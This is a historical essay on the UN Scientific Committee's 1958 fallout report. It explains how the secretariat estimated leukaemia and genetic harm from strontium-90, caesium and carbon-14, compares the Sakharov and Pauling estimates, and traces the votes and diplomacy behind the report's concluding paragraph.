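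Worldwide totals could also reveal how much fission energy a rival's tests had released. One megaton of fission produces roughly 100,000 curies of strontium-90. If surveys of the ground and the atmosphere found 3 million curies, leaving aside what fell near the test sites, all the world's tests must have released about 30 megatons of fission energy. A government that knew its own tests accounted for 20 could attribute the other 10 to its rivals. The real estimates were much rougher, but a testing state might still hesitate to publish everything it knew about its debris because others could use the data in this way.

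Some of the data passed openly from the weapons programme to the United Nations. Project Sunshine, an American study of the worldwide effects of atomic weapons, produced a report dated August 1953 that came out only in 1956. The Americans later gave the Committee a Sunshine bulletin with strontium-90 measurements in human and animal bone, plants, soil, water and air, and a detailed account of the project's chemical methods at Chicago. The arrangement was unequal. Most of the gummed-film network's stations were outside the United States, but the films went to New York, so the American government could know more about the fallout on a country than that country's own government did.

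Herran goes further and argues that governments used diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques to control the scientific debate in the Committee and its public image. Hirsch's memorandum supports the claim about public image, since it describes officials preparing what to tell the press before the scientists had discussed anything. It contains no evidence that anyone altered data or told a scientist what to conclude. Appleyard insisted that the Committee worked free of political pressure. He and Herran could both be largely right, because a government that decides which measurements to submit has less need to pressure anyone at the meetings.

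### What the testing states supplied

Besides the film results and the Sunshine papers, the Americans submitted the National Academy's 1956 reports, measurements of radioactivity in the air along the 80th meridian, and the record of the 1957 congressional hearings on fallout, a huge mass of testimony and opinion that nobody had evaluated. The commission's own monitoring programme covered only long-range fallout, not the intense contamination close to the explosions, but the Americans also submitted a separate report on contaminated areas of the Pacific, which included medical surveys of the Marshall Islanders.

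Britain submitted the Medical Research Council's report, calculations of the dose that British people had received from tests before 1956, and studies of strontium-90 in soil and biological materials. It also reported that its Windscale nuclear works in north-west England was discharging about 2,500 curies of radioactive waste into the sea each month. British scientists put the safe limit at more than 45,000. The country responsible for the discharge thus gave the Committee both the figure and the judgement that it was safe.

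The Soviet contribution is harder to assess. Appleyard wrote that the Committee could draw on research in all fifteen member states, including the Soviet Union, but he did not say how complete each country's reports were. None of the three testing states had to submit all its measurements, and the Committee could not send inspectors to collect the rest, so a list of a government's submissions does not show what it withheld.

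To help fill the gaps, the Committee put questions to other organisations. The World Health Organization answered one on human heredity with the report of a study group that met in Copenhagen in August 1956. The UN agencies for food, weather and education also sent papers. The Committee published detailed arguments and full references with its report so that outside experts could check its work and disagree with it. This was better practice than simply offering official reassurance. But the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission pointed out in 1958 that a number of the government papers were not generally available, so a reader might not be able to obtain a cited paper.

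None of this covered mainland China, because the resolution did not let its government send reports. Anyone estimating the fallout there, where more than a fifth of the world's people lived, had to use measurements taken elsewhere.

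## How the 1958 report estimated harm from fallout

By early 1958 the Committee knew roughly how much strontium-90 lay on the ground and how much was getting into milk. It still had to work out how many people the fallout would harm. Two formulas do most of the work:

- D = ∫ r(t) dt. The dose D is the dose rate r added up over the whole time that the exposure lasts.
- N = P × D × K. The number of cases N is the population P, times the average dose D, times the risk per unit of dose K.

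The formula for N is valid only if harm is proportional to dose down to zero. If harm begins only above a threshold dose, scientists have to ask instead whether anyone's dose is above it.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a United Nations working paper, *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958, A/AC.82/INF.3). The secretariat wrote it with some of the Committee's experts and finished it just before the session of 9 to 13 June 1958. The members did not adopt it because they had no time to study it, but they thought other scientists would find it useful and made it available in a document dated 25 July.

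The working paper shares most of its assumptions with a technical annex to the Committee's report. The main difference is that the annex estimates the number of cases a year in the generation with the highest doses, while the working paper estimates all the cases that would ever occur, a total that does not appear anywhere in the report.

### From the stratosphere to the ground

The scientists assumed that a tenth of the strontium-90 in the stratosphere came down each year, although published estimates ranged from 7 to 20 per cent. They estimated that at the end of 1958, averaged over the globe, about 1.5 millicuries per square kilometre would be falling each year and about 5 would already be on the ground. They divided 1.5 by 0.1 to estimate that 15 millicuries per square kilometre would still be in the stratosphere, three times the amount on the ground. Assuming a rate of 20 per cent a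 year would have halved that estimate to 7.5.

Because so much debris had yet to fall, the scientists had to count future doses as well as past ones. A bomb test exposes people for decades, whatever governments do afterwards, whereas an X-ray delivers its whole dose at once. They called the total dose from a test its "dose commitment". They estimated that stratospheric fallout from all the tests up to the end of 1958 would eventually give the average person's reproductive organs 24 millirem (a millirem, or mrem, is a thousandth of a rem). Only about 3 of the 24 would have arrived by the end of 1958.

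They did not try to predict how many bombs governments would explode. Instead they calculated the eventual harm from one year of testing, on two assumptions about how much strontium-90 the tests put into the stratosphere:

- Steady fallout: tests add just enough to keep fallout at its 1958 rate. That takes 1.875 millicuries a year for each square kilometre of the earth's surface.
- Steady testing: tests go on adding the yearly average for 1954 to 1958, which was 4.25 millicuries.

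In 1958 the fallout rate had not yet caught up with the testing, so if tests had continued at their average rate, fallout would have more than doubled before levelling off. To hold fallout at its 1958 level, governments would have had to cut the debris from their tests by more than half.

### One leukaemia estimate, step by step

The example below follows one year of tests under steady fallout, for people who get their calcium from milk. The numbers are the secretariat's, regrouped to show the multiplication.

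1. Tests put 1.875 millicuries of strontium-90 per square kilometre into the stratosphere.
2. About 80 per cent reaches the ground before it decays, which makes 1.5.
3. Fallout is heaviest at the latitudes where most people live, so the average person's surroundings get twice as much: 3.
4. Strontium-90 atoms last 40 years on average. Over all time the deposit therefore amounts to 3 × 40 = 120 millicurie-years per square kilometre.
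5. For each millicurie per square kilometre in the soil, newly formed bone contains 0.15 strontium units (one unit is a micromicrocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium). That makes 18 unit-years.
6. One strontium unit in bone gives the marrow 0.6 mrem a year: 10.8 mrem.
7. Adult bone renews itself slowly and children have less marrow, so the scientists multiplied by 0.5. The dose commitment is 5.4 mrem, or 0.0054 rem.
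8. The risk is 22.5 cases per million people per rem, and the population is 3,000 million: 0.0054 × 22.5 × 3,000 = about 365 cases of leukaemia.

The scientists listed sixteen steps in estimating the marrow dose alone, and some of their numbers were much better founded than others. The factor of 0.5 is solid, because they tried rates of bone renewal from zero to infinity and it stayed between about 0.5 and 0.8. If bone renews itself quickly, adults take in more strontium, but children lose theirs sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel. The 0.6 mrem is less well founded, because it depends on where the strontium sits in relation to the marrow and on how large the marrow cavities are, and the scientists had little information on either.

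The risk figure is the weakest part of the estimate. The scientists assumed 1.5 extra cases a year per million people per rem, for 15 years after the exposure. They stopped at 15 years because the available data, which included a study of Hiroshima survivors, seemed to show the yearly rate falling after ten. If the risk lasted for life, the number of cases would be 2.3 times higher.

All the evidence also came from far larger doses. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, a body of government lawyers, used the 1958 report when it considered whether nuclear tests were legal, and its *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints long extracts. In them, the scientists acknowledge that any effect on an adult of a single dose below 25 to 50 rem is difficult to detect. The dose in the example, 0.0054 rem, is more than 4,000 times smaller, so nobody could have observed leukaemia from it.

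The secretariat therefore called its results "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge", and did not present them as expected or even likely.

### Why rice eaters had higher doses

If the same 3 billion people get their calcium from rice instead of milk, the estimate rises from 365 cases to 2,190. Only the uptake figure changes. For rice, the scientists used 0.9 strontium units for each millicurie per square kilometre in the soil, six times the figure for milk.

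Bone takes up strontium along with calcium, in an amount that depends on the ratio of strontium to calcium in food. A cow passes calcium into her milk more readily than strontium, so the ratio is lower in milk than in her feed. People who depend on rice and vegetables get their calcium directly from plants, without this reduction. Crops also take up more strontium for every gram of calcium when the soil is low in calcium. According to the extracts that the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee reprinted, such soils were common in Japan, where the rice figures came from, while the American and British soils behind the milk figures were often rich in calcium. Brown rice also had a higher ratio than white rice.

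The rice estimate was probably too high for most people. It assumed that rice supplied all the calcium in the diet, and the Committee acknowledged that its figures for future contamination might be unduly high because they did not account for strontium washing out of the soil. Both estimates are also unrealistic because each assumes that everyone in the world eats the same diet. If half the world lived on each diet, steady fallout would cause about 1,280 cases for every year of testing.

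Even so, the calculation gave Asian governments a particular reason to object to the tests. Hundreds of millions of people in countries without nuclear weapons lived mainly on rice, while the populations of the three countries testing bombs did not.

The Committee's published marrow doses were higher still. For tests up to 1958, it gave 160 mrem over 70 years on a milk diet and 960 on a rice diet. The United Nations working paper gives 83 and 500 as the highest average doses from the same tests. The Committee's doses were probably higher because its annex treated all the calcium in the skeleton as if it matched the current diet. This is nearly true of small children, but the secretariat thought it "obviously an overestimate" for people in general. The secretariat also wrote that its doses did not differ "appreciably" from those in the annex, although the annex's were about twice as high.

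### The dose to the reproductive organs, and genetic harm

Most of the gonad dose came from caesium-137. Plants absorb little of it from the soil, so the caesium in food comes mainly from fresh fallout. Measurements in Britain and the United States put the internal dose from this caesium at about 1 mrem a year in 1956 and 1957. The scientists calculated the external dose, from caesium on the ground, for someone standing in the open and divided it by 10 to allow for weathering and buildings. Other groups had divided by anything from 3 to 21, and the secretariat warned that the real uncertainty might be wider. It then added about 0.5 mrem for each year of testing to account for short-lived debris in the lower atmosphere, but this figure was very uncertain.

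To turn the dose into cases, the scientists started from the genetic defects that occur anyway:

K = (3/7) × f / D₂

Here f is the fraction of births with a serious defect due to natural mutation, and D₂ is the dose that would double the mutation rate. The 3/7 appears because the scientists imagined a population in which everybody has children at 30 and dies at 70, so only the dose in the first 30 of the 70 years can affect the children.

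The secretariat took f as 1 to 4 per cent and the doubling dose, D₂, as 10 to 100 rem. The American and British reports of 1956 had both put the doubling dose at probably 30 to 80, so the range had widened in two years. The most favourable pair (1 per cent and 100 rem) gives 43 cases per million people per rem, and the least favourable (4 per cent and 10 rem) gives 1,710. Under steady testing, each year of tests commits people to 5.3 mrem, which in a population of 5 billion means between 1,140 and 45,600 people with major genetic defects. The scientists presumably used 5 billion instead of 3 billion because genetic harm appears in later generations, when there would be more people.

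These numbers covered only defects that a doctor could identify. The Committee was concerned that more mutations might also slightly lower traits such as intelligence or lifespan across a whole population. It considered this potentially serious but said that nobody could yet estimate it. The worldwide figures also excluded people close to the tests, such as the Marshallese, because their doses varied too much with the weapon, the wind and the rain.

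### If tests stopped, and if they went on

The table shows the highest average doses the secretariat expected, depending on when testing ended. Where there are two numbers, the lower is the estimate for steady fallout and the higher is for steady testing. The row for natural radiation uses 0.1 rem a year, the rate implied by the secretariat's case numbers.

| Tests end in | Gonads, 30 years (mrem) | Marrow, 70 years, milk diet (mrem) | Marrow, 70 years, rice diet (mrem) |
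|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 18 | 83 | 500 |
| 1968 | 35–50 | 150–235 | 900–1,420 |
| 1978 | 49–79 | 205–375 | 1,250–2,250 |
| 1988 | 57–97 | 255–495 | 1,550–3,000 |
| Never | 78–158 | 500–1,130 | 3,000–6,760 |
| Natural radiation | 3,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

If testing had stopped in 1958, the gonad dose from fallout would have stayed below 1 per cent of the natural dose. Medical X-rays gave people far more, about 700 mrem over 30 years in Britain and 3,000 in the United States, according to the national reports of 1956. Fallout looks least alarming compared with doses like these. But if testing continued indefinitely at the average rate for 1954 to 1958, the marrow of people living on rice would eventually receive almost as much radiation from fallout as from nature. Even at the lower rate, another ten years of testing would nearly double the gonad dose from fallout.

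The next table gives the total cases worldwide, for all time, on the linear non-threshold assumption. The last column multiplies the steady-testing figures by five because the secretariat thought those figures also applied to each year from 1954 to 1958. The genetic figures for steady fallout follow from the secretariat's formula and its dose of 2.6 mrem.

| | One year of natural radiation | One year of tests, steady fallout | One year of tests, steady testing | All tests, 1954–1958 |
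|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, milk diet | 6,800 | 365 | 820 | 4,100 |
| Leukaemia, rice diet | 6,800 | 2,190 | 4,920 | 24,600 |
| Major genetic effects, lowest estimate | 21,500 | 560 | 1,140 | 5,700 |
| Major genetic effects, highest estimate | 860,000 | 22,400 | 45,600 | 228,000 |

On these assumptions, a government that stopped testing at once could not reduce the harm shown in the last column. It could only prevent several hundred to several thousand additional cases of leukaemia, and about 560 to 45,600 additional cases of genetic harm, for each further year of testing it avoided.

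### What a threshold would change

Leukaemia may have a threshold, a dose below which the body would repair the damage before any disease developed. The Committee accepted that reddening of the skin has a threshold of this kind. If leukaemia has one too, the leukaemia figures could all be zero. The United Nations paper could only narrow the possible threshold to between 0 and 400 rem.

If radiation causes harm only above a threshold dose, the average dose is the wrong figure to use, because some marrow cells, in small cavities almost enclosed by bone, get about ten times the average. If testing never ended, these cells would get about 68 rem in people living on rice and about 11 in milk drinkers. With a threshold of 50 rem, the rice eaters' most exposed marrow would be over the limit, but the milk drinkers would be safe. With a threshold of 200 rem, neither group would be near it, except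 perhaps where fallout was many times heavier than average.

The secretariat did not estimate the number of leukaemia cases under the threshold assumption. It said only that there would be far fewer cases than people above the threshold. To estimate the number, it needed to know the threshold and how many people were getting unusually high doses, and governments had sent in very little information about those people. For genetic harm, the scientists assumed that there was no threshold for mutations, although the Committee admitted that the evidence for this came from theory and from a limited number of experiments at fairly high doses.

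### A small percentage and a large number

In 1957 the Federation of American Scientists used the average natural background radiation at sea level as its unit of dose. Comparing fallout with background is useful, but different ways of making the comparison give different impressions.

If the whole world had a milk-based diet, the five years of tests from 1954 to 1958 would give a marrow dose commitment of about 60 mrem, less than 1 per cent of the natural dose over a 70-year lifetime. Multiplying that dose by 3 billion people and the risk per rem gives the 4,100 cases of leukaemia in the table. With a rice-based diet, the marrow dose would be about 5 per cent of the natural dose, and the number of cases would be 24,600. The gonad dose of 27 mrem is also less than 1 per cent of the natural dose over 30 years, and it corresponds to between 5,700 and 228,000 people with major genetic defects.

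The percentage depends on the period chosen. Five years of tests look small beside 70 years of natural radiation. The secretariat thought it fairer to compare one year of testing with one year of natural radiation, counting all the harm that each would eventually cause. On that basis, a year of steady testing causes 12 per cent as much leukaemia as a year of natural radiation if everyone lives on milk, and 72 per cent as much if everyone lives on rice.

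On the linear assumption, natural radiation also causes harm. By the secretariat's figures, each year of it eventually causes 6,800 cases of leukaemia and at least 21,500 cases of serious genetic harm. If those figures are right, a dose is not safe merely because it is smaller than the natural one. It could be safe, at least for leukaemia, if there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm and the natural dose and the fallout together stay below it.

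### Carbon-14

The secretariat left carbon-14 out of its totals. Bomb tests had raised the amount in the air by 5 to 10 per cent since 1954. The scientists assumed that three quarters of the new carbon-14 was still in the stratosphere. They also assumed that all of it would eventually mix with the carbon in the oceans and in living things, a pool about 60 times as large as the carbon in the air. Multiplying the measured increase by four and dividing by 60 gives a long-term rise of only a third to two thirds of 1 per cent.

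Natural carbon-14 gives people about 1.5 mrem a year, so the increase in carbon-14 from the tests adds between 0.005 and 0.01 mrem a year. But a carbon-14 atom lasts about 8,000 years on average, and over that time the dose commitment comes to 40 to 80 mrem. This is more than the 27 mrem to the gonads from all the other fallout of the same tests.

The scientists reported carbon-14 separately because most of the dose would arrive so far in the future that they found it hard to weigh against doses within a human lifetime. This is understandable, since nobody can say much about medicine or population in the year 6000, but it fits poorly with their statement elsewhere in the report that the timing of exposure is irrelevant to the total effect. Applying their own genetic formula to a carbon-14 dose of 40 to 80 mrem from the tests up to 1958 adds between 8,600 and 684,000 cases, which would multiply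 the genetic total by roughly 2.5 to 4. The secretariat mentioned in a note to its table of cases that carbon-14 was left out, but a reader who looked only at the totals would not have known how much difference this made.

Two scientists outside the Committee published estimates in 1958 that did include carbon-14. Andrei Sakharov, who was helping to build the Soviet Union's hydrogen bombs, published *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* in a Soviet physics journal in June. According to von Hippel, in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the article was Sakharov's first public expression of concern about the weapons he worked on. Sakharov (1958) calculated that a thermonuclear explosion produces nearly as many neutrons per unit of energy as a fission explosion. A so-called clean bomb, with little or no fission,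 would therefore still make carbon-14.

His estimate then runs as follows:

- Each megaton gives everyone 0.00075 roentgen from carbon-14, spread over about 8,000 years.
- The average population in that time is 30 billion.
- One roentgen causes hereditary disease in one person in 10,000, so each megaton causes about 2,200 cases.
- Cancer and other effects triple the number, to 6,600.
- Strontium and caesium raise it by half, to about 10,000 victims per megaton.

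He put the tests so far at 50 megatons, which made 500,000 victims, and he thought the true number might already be a million.

Sakharov's total was larger than the secretariat's mainly because he assumed six to ten times as many people, included all cancers and not just leukaemia, and counted people born thousands of years later in the same way as people alive in 1958. His population of 30 billion was a guess, and a smaller one would lower his total in proportion. His dose was close to the secretariat's, since fifty megatons at 0.00075 roentgen per megaton comes to about 38 mrem, just under the secretariat's range of 40 to 80. His genetic risk per unit of dose was also towards the low end of the secretariat's range.

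The American chemist Linus Pauling took up the issue of carbon-14 after a 1958 speech by one of his opponents, Willard Libby. Libby, who had invented radiocarbon dating and was then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, spoke about how much carbon-14 the tests had produced. According to Earth Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*, he considered the amount insignificant compared with what occurs naturally, but Pauling used the speech as evidence that the tests produced a great deal of it.

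Pauling (1959) explained to former students of the California Institute of Technology how he estimated the harm from carbon-14. Geneticists thought that radiation caused about a tenth of hereditary defects, and about a hundredth of natural radiation comes from carbon-14. Natural carbon-14 would then cause one hereditary defect in a thousand. Of some 6,000 children born each year with one form of dwarfism, carbon-14 would have caused the condition in about six, though no doctor could identify which ones.

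Pauling listed his own 1958 estimate for carbon-14 from bombs next to one that three Atomic Energy Commission scientists had made at about the same time. Some categories overlap, so the rows do not sum to a total.

| Eventual harm from bomb-test carbon-14 | Pauling | Atomic Energy Commission scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Children with gross physical or mental defects | 275,000 | 100,000 |
| Stillbirths and childhood deaths | 850,000 | 380,000 |
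| Embryonic and neonatal deaths | 2,125,000 | 900,000 |

The estimates from the best-known American critic of testing and from scientists working for the agency that ran the tests thus differed by less than a factor of three. Pauling's figure is also close to Sakharov's when both are expressed per megaton. Pauling assumed 150 megatons and estimated 275,000 children, or about 1,800 per megaton, while Sakharov estimated 2,200 cases of hereditary disease per megaton. The agreement is not as strong as it looks, since everyone relied on much the same genetics, but it shows that the quarrel was only partly about numbers.

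Sakharov thought fallout was mainly a moral question. He rejected the argument that tests were harmless because cosmic rays gave people larger doses. The two world wars, he wrote, had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and nobody concluded from this that war was normal. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents. Cars raise people's standard of living, and a careless driver is legally responsible for the harm, but nobody could prove that a particular death was due to fallout, and people not yet born could not defend themselves. These arguments don't prove that a government was wrong to test, since it might have believed that the weapons prevented a war, but they are a good answer to anyone who thought fallout was acceptable simply because its dose was a small percentage of background.

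## How fifteen governments agreed on the report's conclusions

The secretariat's calculations gave governments a rough idea of how much harm another year of tests might do. The Committee's fifteen scientists still had to agree on what to say, though governments had appointed all of them and three of those governments were testing nuclear weapons. In November 1957 the General Assembly asked the Committee to finish as soon as it could, and seven months later the members agreed on a final chapter.

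### The request of November 1957

Czechoslovakia, an UNSCEAR member that sided with the Soviet Union, raised radiation again in the Assembly's First Committee on 7 November 1957. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 894th Meeting* (1957) records that its delegate, David, called for an immediate and unconditional halt to tests and proposed a UN scientific conference on radiation and health. The conference would meet by the beginning of 1959 and use UNSCEAR's report as the basis for discussion. He pointed out that UNSCEAR had not managed to produce the yearly summaries of world radioactivity the Assembly had requested in 1955.

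James Wadsworth replied for the United States that the Committee was already collecting the findings of scientists everywhere. He said that if the Czechs wanted scientists to give opinions outside their fields, they were proposing a propaganda conference. He added that nobody could discover scientific truth by taking polls. He repeated the usual comparison of fallout with X-rays and natural radiation, and said that even a permanent halt to testing might not measurably reduce harmful radiation, because a wider use of X-rays could more than cancel the gain. At the next meeting, according to the United Nations record, another speaker accused the Americans and the British of belittling the rise in radioactivity from tests.

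Wadsworth said the logical time for the Assembly to decide on further steps would be 1958, after it had studied the Committee's report. This was a reasonable way to put off a conference, but it also made the report more important, because a government that had told everyone to wait for the Committee's findings could not easily dismiss them.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1147 (XII) a week later, on 14 November. The Assembly later summarised the resolution as asking the Committee to complete its report as soon as possible and make it available to all members of the UN and its agencies, and to the second UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Assembly also put the report on its agenda for the autumn of 1958.

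The request made little difference to the timetable. The deadline had always been 1 July 1958, and the Committee finished 18 days early. But the members now knew that political delegates would debate their conclusions within months of reading them.

### The Belgian paragraph

Because the Committee's working groups kept no official minutes, much of the evidence about the drafting comes from what diplomats wrote to each other. The most useful document is the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, which Henry Cabot Lodge sent in secret from New York in mid-May 1958, about a month before the Committee's last session. Lodge had seen a draft of the report. He understood that the department considered a Belgian draft of paragraph 54, the concluding paragraph, the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee".

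That remark implies that the department would have preferred something weaker but had decided it could not get it. The voting in June showed that the Americans had enough support on the Committee to defeat a Soviet text. But they could not force the Soviet Union to accept an American one, and a report that the Soviet scientist had rejected would have looked like a Western document. This is probably why a paragraph from Belgium, a small NATO country, suited them. The telegram does not describe the negotiations behind the paragraph or show that any diplomat wrote it, but it does show that American officials were judging a scientific conclusion line by line before the scientists had adopted it.

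Lodge quoted the main part of the paragraph, and his version is nearly the same as the published one. The paragraph listed ending the contamination of the environment by nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit health. The rest of the chapter was less settled. The paragraph had until recently been number 45, so the members had been adding to or rearranging the text before it, and Lodge described the draft's figures for leukaemia and genetic defects as tentative.

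The Committee therefore had a nearly final conclusion before it had final numbers. This was reasonable because the Belgian sentence did not depend on the numbers. To accept it, a scientist only had to believe that less radiation does less harm. The secretariat's highest estimate of genetic harm was 40 times its lowest, and scientists who believed either one could accept the sentence. Whether tests should stop is a harder question, because the answer depends on how large the harm is and on what a government thinks it gains from testing.

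Lodge also thought the UN report would inevitably lack the qualifications about the security of the West that the National Academy of Sciences had included in its 1956 report. A committee with a Soviet and a Czechoslovak member would never have agreed to write that Western defence might justify some fallout. It could at most leave room for governments to make that argument themselves.

### Three texts and two votes

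The fifth session ran from 9 to 13 June 1958 in New York. The Soviet Union and India each proposed wording. The Committee voted down their proposals but printed them, with the votes, in footnotes. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a dispatch from New York on 10 August, set out the footnotes country by country. The United Arab Republic in the table is the union of Egypt and Syria, which had taken over Egypt's seat.

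| | Soviet draft | Indian draft | Adopted paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | Test explosions should stop immediately | Tests are at present the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination | Ending contamination by nuclear explosions is one of the steps that will benefit health |
| Kind of statement | A demand | A claim about causes | A claim about health |
| For | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States | All fifteen members adopted the report as a whole |
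| Against | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United States | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden | |
| Abstained | Belgium, India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | |

Both lists account for all fifteen members, which makes an error by the news agency less likely. The Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin also confirmed, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958), that his country's draft of paragraph 54 appeared in a footnote on page 41 of the report. The agency quoted the Soviet demand but paraphrased the Indian proposal, whose exact wording might explain some votes better than the summary does.

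The vote against the Soviet draft, 10 to 3 with 2 abstentions, mostly followed the alliances. Of the nine members that had defence treaties with the United States, eight voted with it, and Belgium, whose own text was under consideration, abstained. Of the three members that belonged to neither camp in 1955, Sweden voted against the draft, the United Arab Republic voted for it, and India, which had not asked for a halt in 1955 either, abstained.

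Countries did not vote on India's draft along alliance lines. The United States supported it, Britain and Australia opposed it, and Canada abstained, while the Soviet Union declined to support a statement that blamed nuclear tests.

India's claim should have been fairly easy to accept. X-rays give people a dose but contaminate nothing, so the only sources of contamination besides weapon tests were radioactive waste and accidents. The members had already written, in extracts reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, that the doses from waste and accidents were negligible at present. Wadsworth had conceded in November that every test contaminated the air to some extent. The Americans therefore had to concede very little to support India, and doing so may have helped them look reasonable after they had voted down a halt.

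The five opponents' position is harder to explain, but they may have objected to singling out tests in a chapter that was supposed to cover all sources. The adopted text still came close to India's. In it, the Committee called contamination from nuclear explosions "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels", but stopped just short of the ranking of sources that India wanted.

The Indian draft failed because a proposal needs a majority, and the vote was five to five with five abstentions. One more vote in favor would have carried it, and three of the abstaining members were the Soviet Union and its two partners. They may have been unwilling to vote for a text that described the problem without demanding an end to it. If so, they gave up a UN finding that tests were the main source of contamination in order to stand by a demand that only three members supported.

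### How the adopted paragraph works

In the adopted conclusion, as the N.Z. Press Association quoted it, the Committee wrote that growing contamination from nuclear explosions brought "new and largely unknown hazards" to present and future populations, and that the people exposed could not control those hazards. It concluded that all steps to reduce people's exposure to radiation "will act to the benefit of human health", such as avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". It acknowledged that controlling these sources involved "national and international decisions which lie outside the scope of its work".

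The word "will" is surprisingly firm, given that leukaemia might have a threshold. The claim is defensible only because of genetic harm, for which the members assumed there was no threshold. They were more careful elsewhere in the conclusions, where they wrote that the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to do genetic harm "and perhaps also somatic" harm. The "perhaps" reflects the dispute over whether leukaemia has a threshold.

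The list of examples puts weapon tests next to hospital X-rays, which is roughly what the British and Americans had wanted in 1955. The comparison makes the tests look less harmful, because X-rays gave larger doses. But the Committee did not treat the two alike. It asked doctors only to avoid "unnecessary" exposure, which allows that some X-rays are worth the risk, but it did not put "unnecessary" before "contamination". If it had, every testing government could have answered that its own tests were necessary.

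The surrounding paragraphs also weaken the comparison with natural background. The members separated the sources of radiation that people could change (medical and occupational exposure and weapon testing) from those they could not (natural radiation and the debris already in the stratosphere). On that view, it hardly matters that nature gives a larger dose than fallout, because no government can change natural radiation. The members added that fallout reached the whole world's population, while only some people received medical or occupational doses. Vasily Kuznetsov had made a similar argument for the Soviet Union in 1955, and the Western scientists had now signed a statement quite close to his.

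In its clause on nuclear weapons, the Committee wrote of ending contamination, whereas the Soviet draft had demanded an end to test explosions. The Committee's wording was the clause's most useful feature for the testing states, because a government could in principle satisfy it by exploding bombs that left no fallout. Lodge noted that the United States could say it was developing such bombs, but he still expected people to read the paragraph as a call to suspend tests.

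The reply about clean bombs was weak in 1958 because David had already told the Assembly, citing the American congressional hearings of 1957, that every nuclear explosion could be expected to produce some radioactive material. Underground tests were a better example. When the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee judged the legality of testing in 1964, it condemned all other test explosions but gave no opinion on underground ones, because it lacked evidence that they did harm.

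Paragraph 54 contains no "should". One might conclude that the members thought recommendations were none of their business, but they had made one in the chapter on genetics. There they wrote that exposures to radiation "should be reduced wherever possible", and that people ought to weigh the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures carefully. Combine that with paragraph 54 and the argument runs:

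1. Exposure should be reduced wherever possible.
2. Ending contamination by nuclear explosions would reduce exposure.
3. So governments should end that contamination wherever possible.

The Committee printed both premises but left out the conclusion. That conclusion is close to the Soviet demand but not identical, because a government might say that a halt was not "possible" without inspection or a wider disarmament treaty.

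The scientists had fair reasons to stop there. The General Assembly had not asked for policy advice in Resolution 913 (X). A health ministry could act alone on advice about X-rays, but a test halt required enemies to negotiate, and the scientists had no evidence about what the weapons were worth. But they had not measured the benefits of X-rays either. They had told others to weigh those benefits, and they could have used the same words to ask governments to weigh the benefits and hazards of each test.

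### Underestimates and exaggerations

The members acknowledged that they could be wrong in either direction. They warned that even a slow rise in radioactivity "might eventually cause appreciable damage to large populations" before anyone could identify radiation as the cause, so mankind had to "proceed with great caution in view of a possible underestimation". They also said that they might be exaggerating the hazards of long exposure to low levels of radiation, and that only intensive research could establish the truth.

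The final chapter contains reasons for both worries. In the reprinted extracts, the members wrote that humans might be unusually vulnerable to radiation, and that some embryonic cells in laboratory cultures responded to as little as 1 rad. They also cited conflicting studies. An analysis of death rates among American radiologists suggested that long exposure shortened their lives, while British studies found no such effect. Under Sir Pierson Dixon's 1955 plan, the members could have stopped there, but they went a little further and used the disagreement to argue for collecting more data on people with long exposure to low doses.

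Some passages contain both a reassurance and a warning. In one, the members wrote that unborn children received less than 1 per cent as much radiation from strontium-90 in their bones as from natural sources, but that this would eventually rise to about 10 per cent if testing continued at the same rate. A defender of past tests could accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent of future tests the second.

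However, the members saw a possible underestimate as a reason to act cautiously, and a possible exaggeration only as a reason for research. Simple arithmetic supports this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate is 1,000 deaths, and that 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely to be the true figure. The average is 3,700. When an estimate might be wrong by the same factor in either direction, the high possibilities add more to the expected harm than the low ones take away. This is a reason to take the risk more seriously than the best estimate suggests, although it does not settle how much military advantage, if any, would justify the risk.

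The members' broadest warning was that anyone evaluating the effects could produce only "tentative estimates with wide margins of uncertainty". They put it in paragraph 57, which dealt with the numerical estimates, three paragraphs after the conclusion about health. This placement makes sense if the members were unsure how much harm fallout did but fairly sure that less fallout would be better.

By December there was new evidence both that the harm from fallout might have been overestimated and that it might have been underestimated, so UNSCEAR had been right not to commit itself to either view. Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist after whom the modern unit of dose is named, told the First Committee that recent work cast doubt on whether mutations stayed proportional to dose when the doses were very small and spread over long periods. If leukaemia also came from mutations in body cells, long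 exposure to small amounts of strontium and caesium might do negligible harm. He also reported that some fallout particles were radioactive enough to kill the cells they touched within hours, and that radioactivity in the upper air over Sweden had reached five times its previous record.

### What the footnotes were worth

The Soviet Union benefited from its defeat because a UN publication now recorded that it had asked for an immediate halt and that ten governments, including its two nuclear rivals, had refused. The adopted wording did not hurt Zorin's position either. In December he told the First Committee that the Soviet draft had made the point "more forthrightly", as if the two texts differed mainly in tone.

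The Americans could cite the same footnote against anyone who claimed that the Committee had called for an end to testing, since the Committee had considered that proposal and rejected it by more than three to one. India could show that half of the members who took a side had agreed with its view of where the contamination came from.

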